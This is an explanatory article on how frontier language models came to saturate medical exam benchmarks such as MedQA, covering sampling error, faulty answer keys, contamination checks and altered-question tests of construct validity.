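# Saturated medical exam benchmarks and the clinical tasks that could replace them

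## What do medical exam benchmarks ask of a model, and when is one saturated?

A medical exam benchmark is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions taken from, or modelled on, the exams doctors sit for a licence or a training post. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can handle medicine. The most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, now answer about 96% of the questions correctly on MedQA, the most used of these benchmarks. Their scores are so close together that the test no longer ranks them. Researchers have therefore turned to tasks closer to the daily work of a clinic, such as phenotype extraction, which means finding a patient's observable features in free-text notes and giving each one a standard code.

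### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark pairs a set of tasks with a scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, the rule is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. To get a single letter from a model, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. In some runs, they put up to five solved examples before the question.

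Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public ranking with 95 entries, relies instead on instructing models to write the letter of their chosen answer, which a script then looks for. One model, Command R+, sometimes left out the letter and scored 2.65%. Random guessing among four options would average 25%, so such a low score most likely reflects the missing letters rather than ignorance of medicine.

A score also has sampling error. The standard error for an accuracy s on n questions is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For a model that scores 96% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the standard error is about 0.55 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 1.1 points either way, so two models half a point apart are effectively tied.

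### The main exam benchmarks

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. They collected 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from real and mock exams freely accessible online. A "MedQA score" nearly always means the score on the English part, whose questions follow the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The team randomly assigned 80% of the questions to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing, which gave an English test set of 1,273 questions. To stay within fair use, they deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four. For questions that had five options, this raised the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

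MedMCQA is far larger and its questions are far shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gathered 193,155 questions in 21 subjects from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, the exams through which Indian medical graduates compete for postgraduate places, and from mock tests for them. The average question has about 13 words. One that Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, reprint is simply which ultrasound finding has the strongest association with an abnormal number of chromosomes. (The answer is cystic hygroma, a fluid-filled swelling, usually at the neck of the fetus.)

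Published MedMCQA scores are not all based on the same questions. Pal and colleagues put 6,150 AIIMS questions in the test set and 4,183 NEET questions in the development set. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025), a survey of medical rankings, gives the test set size as 4,183, and *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) lists 2,816.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) usually appears alongside these two, although it is not an exam. It uses research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two medical students labelled 1,000 such questions, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and 500 of those questions form the test. The student who worked without the conclusions agreed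 with the final labels 78.0% of the time. Answering "yes" to every question scores 55.2%.

MMLU, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Medical researchers use six of these subjects, which together have 1,089 test questions: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. The professional medicine questions come from USMLE practice material, so high scores on them and on MedQA are not independent findings.

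Singhal and colleagues combined all four sets into MultiMedQA and added three collections of questions from the public: LiveQA, MedicationQA and their own HealthSearchQA, which contains 3,375 common health searches. All three require long written answers. Some of the existing reference answers came from librarians or automated tools, so Singhal and colleagues had clinicians rate the models' answers instead. A single quoted MultiMedQA score usually comes from one of the multiple-choice parts.

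| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Options | Test questions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exam style | 4 | 1,273 | 167 |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 4 | 6,150 as first published | 19 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 3 | 500 | 316 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Practice questions and course material | 4 | 1,089 | 56 |

The lengths are those in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, and the figure for PubMedQA evidently includes the abstract.

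### One question, step by step

The MedQA paper includes the case of a 57-year-old man who has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months and keeps falling. Some of his relatives have had "musculoskeletal problems". His right forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak. His right leg is stiff, and his big toe moves upward when the doctor strokes the sole (a positive Babinski sign). The candidate must choose which of five options is most likely associated with the cause: either of two inherited immune gene variants (HLA-B8 and HLA-DR2), a mutation in the gene SOD1, a mutation in the gene SMN1, or a viral infection.

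No option names the man's disease, so the candidate has to work it out. Wasting and weak reflexes point to damage in the lower motor neurons, the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. Stiffness and the Babinski sign point to damage in the upper motor neurons, which run from the brain down to the spinal cord. Damage to both, starting on one side and getting worse, suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). SMN1 is linked to spinal muscular atrophy, which spares the upper motor neurons, and HLA-DR2 is linked to multiple sclerosis, which rarely causes wasting in a forearm. The family history hints at the inherited form of ALS, which mutations in SOD1 can cause. Jin and colleagues trace the answer to three passages in a standard textbook.

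Tests like this are often called knowledge retrieval because, as the case shows, each step towards the answer is a textbook fact. MedQA treats answering as a matter of looking things up. It comes with 18 English textbooks, and medical experts found enough evidence in them to answer 88 of 100 sampled US questions.

On its own, though, a search engine that matched each option, together with the question, against the textbooks scored only 36.1% on the US test, 11 points above chance. Doctors who read the top 25 paragraphs it returned found no useful evidence for 68 of 100 US questions, compared with 4 of 100 from mainland China. Among the sampled questions, 98% of the US ones described a patient, while 75% of the mainland Chinese ones tested a single fact. A search on the falling man's symptoms may well turn up ALS, but it will seldom turn up the gene, because the question doesn't name the diagnosis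 that connects the two.

*Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a smaller share of questions that require inference. Its classifier, built with expert labels from another benchmark, rated only 32.8% of questions across medical benchmarks as reasoning-heavy. That figure is an average over several question sets, including some with one-line questions, whereas the 98% is the share of US questions that present a case, even an easy one. Reasoning-heavy questions also tend to be much longer, so the classifier may partly be tracking length. The label "knowledge retrieval" fits most of MedMCQA but describes MedQA rather poorly.

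Even a long exam case leaves out much of a doctor's reasoning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes that reasoning as a loop of abduction (proposing diagnoses that would explain the findings), deduction (working out what each diagnosis predicts and which test would tell them apart) and induction (weighing the evidence as it builds up). In the ALS case, the examiner has printed the right answer among the options and has already taken the history and examined the patient, so the candidate never has to decide what to ask next.

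### What the USMLE is for

Each US state licenses its own doctors, and the USMLE gives the state medical boards a common test. Before it was introduced in 1992, several different exams led to a licence. The USMLE has three parts, or Steps, described in USMLE (2024). Students typically take Step 1 in their second year of medical school and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge in their third or fourth. Step 1 has up to 280 questions on the basic sciences, and Step 2 has up to 318 on the care of patients under supervision. Doctors take Step 3 after starting residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. It has up to 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 simulated cases.

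Examinees typically must answer about 60% of the items correctly to pass, according to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, though the exact share varies by Step and exam form. The standard is absolute, so no fixed proportion has to fail. USMLE's *Performance Data* shows that 93% of first-time candidates from US MD-granting schools passed Step 1 in 2025.

Passing the exam is only one requirement for a medical licence. *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), also lists a medical degree, at least one year of postgraduate training (two or three in some states), and evidence of physical, mental and moral fitness to practise. The exam can be a written test because other people have watched the candidate work with patients. A model with the same score has no such record. The USMLE programme cites research linking better exam performance to better patient outcomes,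 but the doctors studied had also completed the training, so the correlation does not automatically apply to a model.

### Saturation and headroom

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are close to its ceiling and differ by no more than chance would produce. It calls a tie at low scores stagnation, since a better kind of model may yet break the tie. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable one. On MedQA it is probably less than the roughly four points between the leaders and 100%, because the answer key is wrong for some questions.

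To measure how tightly the leaders cluster, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and compute a saturation index S:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to the noise, and a value of 0.9 or above is labeled "very high". The index uses the square root of n instead of the usual n so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions do not look unsaturated merely because their error bars are tiny.

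In the Vals AI ranking of April 2026, the best MedQA score is 96.52% and the fifth-best is 96.09%, on a sample of 2,000 questions. These figures give an SE of 4.0 percentage points, an R of 0.11 and an index of 0.99. Using n instead of its square root lowers SE to 0.6 points and the index to 0.59, which is only "moderate". Akhtar and colleagues found that the same change barely altered the order of the 60 benchmarks they studied (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The band is therefore less reliable than the finding that the top MedQA scores are tied, since the gap of 0.43 points is well within 1.96 standard errors on either calculation.

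The index doesn't measure how close scores are to the true ceiling, because it uses the best observed score in place of that ceiling. Five models that all score about 40% could get an index just as high. The case that MedQA is saturated therefore depends on how high the scores are as well as how close together they are. Saturation is not always a bad sign, because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, the task can count as solved if the test measured the right thing.

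*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adopts the same definition and index. Others use the term more loosely. Sayed and Schuldt, for instance, call a benchmark saturated once models reach baseline human performance, which on MedQA happens well before the models become indistinguishable.

### Passing, matching experts and reaching the ceiling

Three scores on the MedQA scale are easy to confuse. The passing score is about 60%. The usual "expert" score is about 87%, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as the accuracy of a USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile. As a rough check, the physician's blog post *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (The Sheriff of Sodium, 2020) quotes a mean of about 74% and a standard deviation of 8 to 9 points for a licensing exam that the blogger takes to be Step 2, which would put the 95th percentile near 88% if scores follow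 a bell curve. The ceiling is higher still, somewhere between the best score so far and 100%.

In the Vals AI ranking, GPT 3.5 scores 58.5%, just below the pass mark, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model scores 62.6%, just above it. GPT 4o scores 88.2%, slightly above the expert mark. The leader, o1, scores eight points higher than GPT 4o, a gap far larger than sampling error could produce, so MedQA still separated models that had outscored nearly all human candidates.

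The human marks are approximate. The 60% applies to the live exam, whereas MedQA mixes real and mock questions, has one fewer wrong option per question and contains no simulated cases. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for MedQA, reasoning that the best students earn almost full marks and the worst fail.

Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models you compare. The top ten entries in the Vals AI ranking are within 0.7 points of each other, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. Scores lower in the ranking differ more. The three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), score 62.6%, 84.8% and 88.2%, and GPT 4o Mini trails GPT 4o by almost 16 points. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building by running a small model on its own computers can still use MedQA to rule out weak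 candidates.

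## How did scores reach the ceiling, and what can the test still tell us?

### From 37% to 96% in four years

When Jin and colleagues published MedQA in 2020, their best neural network answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, barely more than their plain textbook search did. Their networks had a few hundred million parameters at most and needed separate training for each task. By late 2022 the record was about 50%, held by PubMedGPT, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on biomedical papers.

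In December 2022, Singhal and colleagues at Google passed the 60% mark with Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 67.6%. They gave it a few solved examples, had it write out its reasoning, and took the majority answer from repeated attempts at each question. People often credit this score to Med-PaLM, a later version that the team adapted to write long answers to medical questions.

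In March 2023 Nori, King and colleagues reported in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored 81.4% with five solved examples in the prompt. Two months later Google reported 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which combined a stronger base model with medical training. That score was about level with a USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile.

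The next few points came from changes in how researchers used the models. In November 2023 a Microsoft team raised GPT-4 to 90.2% with a method called Medprompt. For each test question, Medprompt shows GPT-4 similar questions from the training set, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. It then asks the test question several times, reordering the options each time, and takes the most common answer. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, which searched the web when its attempts at a question disagreed.

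OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering, made most of this unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues gave it a simple prompt, and it scored 96.0%. Adding solved examples, which had helped every earlier model, tended to lower its score.

The top score has hardly moved since then. In the April 2026 ranking by Vals AI, o1, the full version of that 2024 model, still leads with 96.52%. GPT 5.1 has 96.38%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, has 96.37%.

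The historical scores come from different teams using different prompts, so small differences between them mean little. Vals AI also tested o1-preview and got 93.0%, three points below Microsoft's figure. Sampling error would explain a gap of about 1.5 points. The rest must come from differences in the prompt, the choice of questions or how answers were extracted. The three-point gap is more than four times the gap between first and tenth place in the Vals AI ranking.

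### What the archived ranking still separates

Vals AI archived MedQA on the grounds that almost all recently released models score over 95%, but its own table doesn't support that. Only 13 of the 95 entries are above 95%, including just four of the nine models released in early 2026. The other five are Grok 4.20 (94.6%), Kimi K2.5 (94.4%), GLM 5 (94.3%), MiniMax-M2.5 (92.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.1%). All nine score above 92%. Retiring the test was still reasonable for anyone comparing the leaders, because the top dozen are tied, as the next part shows.

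Besides the differences between large and small models, the table still shows how much reasoning before answering helps, and it helps the weaker models most:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.9% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.9% | 93.2% |

When models are about equally accurate, users can choose between them on price. GPT 5 Mini scores 96.06% and costs $0.25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $2 per million output tokens. The o1 model scores less than half a point higher but costs $15 and $60.

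Llama 4 Maverick scores 43.3%, almost 20 points below the smallest Llama 3.1, an older and much smaller model. As with Command R+, the cause is probably incorrectly formatted answers rather than a lack of knowledge. GPT 5.2 scores 94.1%, about two points below GPT 5.1. That drop is too large to be chance, but it may reflect how long each model reasoned by default.

Vals AI built its version of the test to look for racial bias, and the ranking looks different on the questions it altered for that purpose. The team asked GPT 4o to list stereotypes about Black, Hispanic, White, Asian and Indigenous patients, then inserted them into the questions without changing the right answers. Two models, Llama 3.1 70B and o1, did significantly worse with every group's stereotypes, although o1 had led on the plain questions. Since the stereotypes about White patients also lowered their scores, some of the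 drop may come from irrelevant text of any kind, and Vals AI asks for more testing before anyone calls the models biased. Even so, the altered questions exposed a weakness in o1, which had almost no room left to improve on the originals.

### How large a gap has to be

Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA. The English test set has only 1,273, so the sample must include questions from the parts meant for training and development. The listed scores can't come from a single pass, since one pass over 2,000 questions can only give multiples of 0.05%, and 96.52% isn't one. They are presumably averages over several runs or several versions of the questions. Averaging reduces the effect of a model's inconsistency from run to run, but it adds no new questions, so 2,000 is still the right sample size for calculating the sampling error.

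For the leader, the standard error is

√(0.9652 × 0.0348 / 2000) ≈ 0.41 percentage points.

The standard error is 0.41 points for the leader's score and 0.44 points for the tenth-place score, Claude Opus 4.5's 95.88%. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.41² + 0.44²), or about 0.60 points. The actual gap is 0.64 points, or 1.06 standard errors, which is well below the usual threshold of 1.96. By this unpaired test, the leader's score is indistinguishable from every score down to twelfth place. Thirteenth place, at 95.21%, just crosses the threshold, but one such crossing is weak evidence among so many comparisons.

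The two models did not answer separate sets, however. They answered the same questions, and a paired comparison uses that fact. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between them. Only the disagreements count. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly, and c the number that only the second does. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, so b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that, roughly as

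z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The difference b − c is fixed by the two totals, but b + c depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. On 2,000 questions, first place misses about 70 and tenth place about 83. The same 13-question gap can then lead to different verdicts:

| Questions both miss | Only first place right | Only tenth place right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 67 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 53 | 40 | 0.21 |
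| 60 | 23 | 10 | 0.04 |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of three questions, and at that overlap the paired test does no better than the unpaired one. With an overlap of 60 questions, the gap becomes significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Strong models tend to miss the same questions. García-Hidalgo (2026) gave four Spanish exams to 12 configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude models, each with two prompts. All 12 correctly answered the same 668 of 828 questions (80.7%). The best configuration scored 94.8%. If all 12 had scored that high and made their mistakes independently, they would all have been right on only about 53% of the questions. Part of the overlap comes from testing the same few models repeatedly, but the overlap is large enough to make paired tests worthwhile.

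A paired test needs the result for each question, but the Vals AI ranking lists only totals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* has these results for 13 models on 1,000 questions, with each answer scored 1 or 0. A researcher could also use such a table to set aside the questions that every model gets right. In the Spanish study, that would leave 160 questions to distinguish the 12 configurations.

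Even a statistically significant difference would only show that one model matches the answer key slightly more often. When the top models miss only three or four questions in a hundred, the quality of the key matters as much as the sample size.

### Wrong keys and the attainable score

Suppose a share e of the questions is faulty, either because the recorded answer is wrong or because nobody can answer the question as written. Suppose also that a sound answerer, one who gets every good question right, matches the key on a share g of the faulty ones. The highest score that such an answerer can expect is

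ceiling = 1 − e + e × g.

The best published estimate of e for MedQA comes from the Med-Gemini paper. Saab and colleagues had US physicians review the test questions again, and found 7.4% unfit for evaluation. About 3.8% lacked necessary information, 2.9% had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% were ambiguous. If a sound answerer could only guess among four options on these questions, g would be 0.25 and the ceiling would be

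1 − 0.074 + 0.074 × 0.25 = 0.9445, or about 94.5%.

Yet sixteen entries in the Vals AI table score above that figure, the leaders by two points. If the same share of questions is faulty, o1 must have matched the answer key on at least 53% of the faulty ones to reach 96.52%, even if it answered every sound question correctly.

Some faulty questions are easier to guess than they look. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, had a practising physician review samples from four question sets. The physician picked out three MedQA questions as impossible to answer:

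- A 23-year-old woman is embarrassed about her nails. The question refers to a photograph that is missing, and asks what other finding is likely.
- A 63-year-old man has chest pain, an irregular pulse of 136 and a blood pressure of 85/55. The question asks for the next step in management, but his ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is missing.
- A question refers to the summary of a study on HIV treatment and lymphoma, also missing. It reports that taking the treatment reliably was linked to a lower risk of lymphoma in patients with low counts of a certain immune cell, but not in those with higher counts, and asks what explains the difference.

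Without the photograph, answering the first question is close to guessing. In the second, the fast, irregular pulse and low blood pressure suggest an unstable heart rhythm, and the standard treatment for that is an electric shock. The third describes a textbook case of effect modification, in which one factor changes the strength of the link between two others, and a student of epidemiology would recognise it without the summary. A model could therefore answer two of the three questions legitimately, even though they are defective.

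García-Hidalgo's results support a high value of g for missing pictures. When models answered the Spanish image questions without the images, their odds of a correct answer were about a ninth of their odds on other questions. A model that gets 95% of the other questions right would therefore get roughly 68% of the image questions right, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

When the key is wrong, however, a sound answerer will choose the true answer and lose the mark. If g is 0.68 for questions with missing information, 0 for wrong keys and 0.5 for ambiguous questions, the expected loss is about 1.2 + 2.9 + 0.35 points. That puts the ceiling near 95.5%, a point below the leaders. Sampling differences could explain a gap that small, and the reviewing physicians may have been wrong about some answers. But on these figures MedQA has no measurable room for improvement left, and a model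 that scores much higher must be agreeing with answers that physicians rejected.

Some questions are faulty because the answer key assumes something they don't state. Vals AI illustrates racial bias with a question about a 71-year-old woman who has been tired for eight months. Her alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme found mainly in liver and bone, is 100 U/L. The keyed answer is to measure another enzyme, GGT, to check whether the raised level comes from the liver. One model called the level normal and chose a vitamin D test instead, citing stereotypes about the patient's diet. Its reasoning about diet was poor, but most laboratories would also report 100 U/L as normal in an adult. The keyed answer makes sense only with a lower reference range, which the question doesn't give. If the level is normal, the option to test her iron stores is at least as defensible.

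The physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found similar faults in other question sets. One MedMCQA question asks which blade angle is right for cleaning below the gum, but its four options are just the letters A, B, C and D. Another asks for the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide and gives four numbers without units. In CareQA, a set drawn from Spanish exams, the answer marked correct for treating a diabetic patient's abscess is surgical drainage, but the physician noted that the patient should also get antibiotics. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common each kind of fault is.

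### The perfect score of September 2026

In July 2023 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, claimed the first AI score above 90% on the USMLE (OpenEvidence, 2023). The company said that single-point differences on the exam translate into highly impactful differences in performance, but one point is well inside the sampling error on an exam of a few hundred questions. In 2025 it reported a score of 100%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. The live exam's questions are secret, so claims like these rest on practice or sample questions.

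The latest record on MedQA is a perfect score. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that the company's Darwin model had scored 100%. Darwin is a research preview, open only to partner institutions and researchers. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the number of questions as 660 and reports scores of 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores correspond to two, five and six missed questions, respectively.

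Darwin missed no questions, so every question a rival missed counts in Darwin's favour, and those misses are all the data a paired test needs. Claude Fable 5 missed two, which gives a p-value of 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses land the same way. The p-value is 0.06 against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.03 against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the latter is no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. Even with no misses in 660 questions, Darwin's true error rate could still be as high as 0.45% at 95% confidence.

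The choice of questions is a bigger problem. OpenEvidence calls MedQA "fully-independent" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, but it ran this evaluation itself. The evaluation used 660 questions, about half the standard test set, and TechTarget's account doesn't include the answer key or explain how the questions were chosen. If OpenEvidence chose them at random and used the original key, about 49 should be faulty by the Med-Gemini estimate, and about 19 of those should have a wrong answer recorded as right. A perfect score would then mean that Darwin gave the wrong answer to every one of those 19 or so questions. This could happen if the questions and their recorded answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

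The other explanation is that OpenEvidence removed the faulty questions or corrected the key. In that case 100% could be a fair result, but it would not be comparable to the scores in the high 90s, which came from a test with more errors. The rivals' results make this explanation somewhat more likely. Models from three other companies all scored above 99% on the same questions, whereas the best score on the Vals AI sample five months earlier was 96.5%. If the questions were a random sample with the original key, these models would all have had to reproduce nearly every error, which is possible because the questions and answers have been public since 2020. A list of the 660 questions with the key used would show which explanation is right.

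OpenEvidence cautioned that these benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use such tools to support their own judgment.

### Do models find the same questions hard?

A new exam avoids some of these problems. García-Hidalgo tested models on the papers that Spain set in January 2026 for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models were all released before then, so they can't have memorised the questions. The best configuration answered 795 of the 839 valid items correctly (94.8%), and the strongest configurations again scored close together near the top. Old, public questions therefore don't fully explain high exam scores.

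García-Hidalgo also compared which questions were hard for the human candidates and for the 12 model configurations. The study measured each question's facility, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, separately for each group. The rank correlation between the two sets of facilities was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.45. A value of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

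The correlation could not reach 1, because all 12 configurations answered the same four-fifths of the questions correctly, and those questions tie for easiest. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo simulated models that faced the same scale of difficulty as people but had a uniform advantage, which gave a correlation of 0.63, with a predicted range of 0.59 to 0.66. The observed correlation is well below that range, so some of the models' remaining mistakes are on questions that people find manageable.

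An examiner can reasonably expect a candidate who scores 95% to have missed the hardest questions, but that expectation is less safe for a model with the same score. The evidence comes from one year's exams, one run per configuration and four underlying models from two companies, so the exact correlation may not carry over to other models. It stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 when García-Hidalgo changed which configurations to include.

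The models' wrong answers provided no evidence that the models share people's specific misconceptions. Across 672 errors, the models chose the wrong option most popular with human candidates about as often as predicted by a baseline that weighted each wrong option by its plausibility. The difference was 1.25 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

Simple test-taking tricks would not have produced high scores either. Always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6%, and a classifier trained on surface features of the questions did no better.

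Questions with images remained a clear weakness. Even with the image supplied, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of those for other questions. MedQA can't measure this weakness because it contains only text.

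## Can a model score highly without the ability the exam is meant to test?

A language model can answer medical exam questions correctly without the knowledge of medicine, or the ability to apply it to a patient, that people take a high score to show. It may have seen the question before, rule out options that look wrong, favour options in a certain position, or match the case to a familiar type and miss the details. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers examine it by changing the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to someone with that ability, then measuring how far the scores fall.

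### Has the model seen the questions?

One check for contamination is to give the model the first half of a question and ask it to write the rest. Nori, King and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2023 and found no near-exact matches in the official USMLE material they used. A match would be strong evidence of memorisation, because a patient description can continue in many ways. Finding no match is much weaker evidence against contamination, because the model may remember the answer but not the wording, or may have read the question in a paraphrase or another language.

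In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used a related method called the Data Contamination Quiz, in which a model has to pick out the original question from among reworded copies. They ran it on questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams for Polish medical and dental graduates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated contamination was 17.5% to 18.0% for 2015 and 13.5% to 18.0% for 2026. Meta released that model in 2024, so it can't have seen the 2026 exam unless the examiners reused old questions. The 2026 estimate must therefore be mostly noise, and the 2015 estimate is hardly any higher. Across the six models they checked, they found no consistent drop for the newest exam. The quiz can't detect whether a model has seen the answers, though these are harder to find online than the questions.

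Testing a model on an exam newer than its training data is more decisive, and the high scores on the Spanish exam papers of January 2026 rule out word-for-word recall as the main explanation. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports similar results from Japan, where GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions. Those scores combine the 2019 and 2025 national exams, so they don't show whether the models did better on the older exam.

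Even a new exam can contain near copies of old questions, because examiners ask about the same diseases and treatments every year. A small amount of memorisation could still determine the order of the top-ranked models.

### How much do the options give away?

The answer options alone can help a model choose correctly. Lasik and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2024) in which models saw the options but not the question. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points, and could sometimes infer a plausible question from the options.

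*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while one that picks the most plausible remaining answer will get the question wrong. A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Many MedQA questions ask for the best choice available, so removing it may make the second best correct, which probably explains many of the 32 exclusions.

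The study tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. According to *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, from the science news service Scimex, DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. But these figures may be the drops from each model's original score rather than total errors, in which case the models made more mistakes. Either way, Llama 3.3 did far worse than DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering.

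Lasik and colleagues altered questions on a much larger scale. Their collection has 38,431 questions from Polish exams in medicine, dentistry, pharmacy and laboratory diagnostics, including some English versions. They could alter 68% of them, in one of four ways:

- Where each option was a combination of numbered statements, such as "1 and 3", the model had to list all the true statements itself.
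- Where an option read "answers C and D are correct", the team removed it and asked the model to select every right answer.
- In other questions, "None of the answers is correct" replaced the right answer.
- Where the question made sense without its options, the team removed them and had the model write an answer.

The best of the 21 models was Qwen3.5-122B, released in 2026. Its average score fell from 77.3% to 47.0% on questions that still had answer options. It averaged 63.1% on the questions without options.

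Guessing explains only a small part of that 30-point drop. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses among five options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/5. At a score of 77.3%, k is about 71.6%, so guesses contributed less than six points.

Stricter marking could explain much more. A model must list the true statements, and it earns the mark only if the whole list is right. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). A model with good but imperfect knowledge could therefore lose this many points without having relied on tricks. Doctors would also lose marks under this rule, and without their scores on the altered questions, it is hard to say how much of the drop is specific to models.

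Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the free-text answers. Of the 743 answers that medical experts also marked, it accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220, so the true free-text scores may be somewhat lower than reported.

One small medical model, MediPhi, gained 3.8 points on the altered Polish questions. It tended to choose "None of the answers is correct", which was right in every question where that option replaced the correct answer. A fairer version of both this test and the altered MedQA test would include questions where "none" is wrong.

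### Do order and wording matter?

Models can also prefer a certain letter or position in the list, regardless of what the option says. Lasik and colleagues found that the prompt can create such a preference. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer to show the required format, and models tended to favour the letter in the sample. After the team simplified the instruction and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 42.9% to 63.1%. Some of that gain probably came from better-formatted answers. The score of the much larger Qwen3.5-122B changed by only 0.7 points.

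*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on MedQA after changing one instruction from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct". The median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90%, while the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by more than 35%.

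### Does the model rely on familiar patterns?

A doctor who has seen many similar patients may settle on the usual diagnosis and overlook the detail that rules it out. This is an example of the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a solution that worked before to a problem it doesn't fit. The habit seldom lowers exam scores, because exam questions tend to describe typical cases.

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) introduced the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (M-ARC), a set of questions designed so that habitual answers are wrong. In the ALS case from MedQA, for example, a question writer could keep the man's wasted forearm, falls and family history but remove the stiff leg and the Babinski sign. Without that evidence of upper motor neuron damage, the SMN1 mutation would become a much stronger candidate,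 but a model that matched the story to ALS would still choose SOD1.

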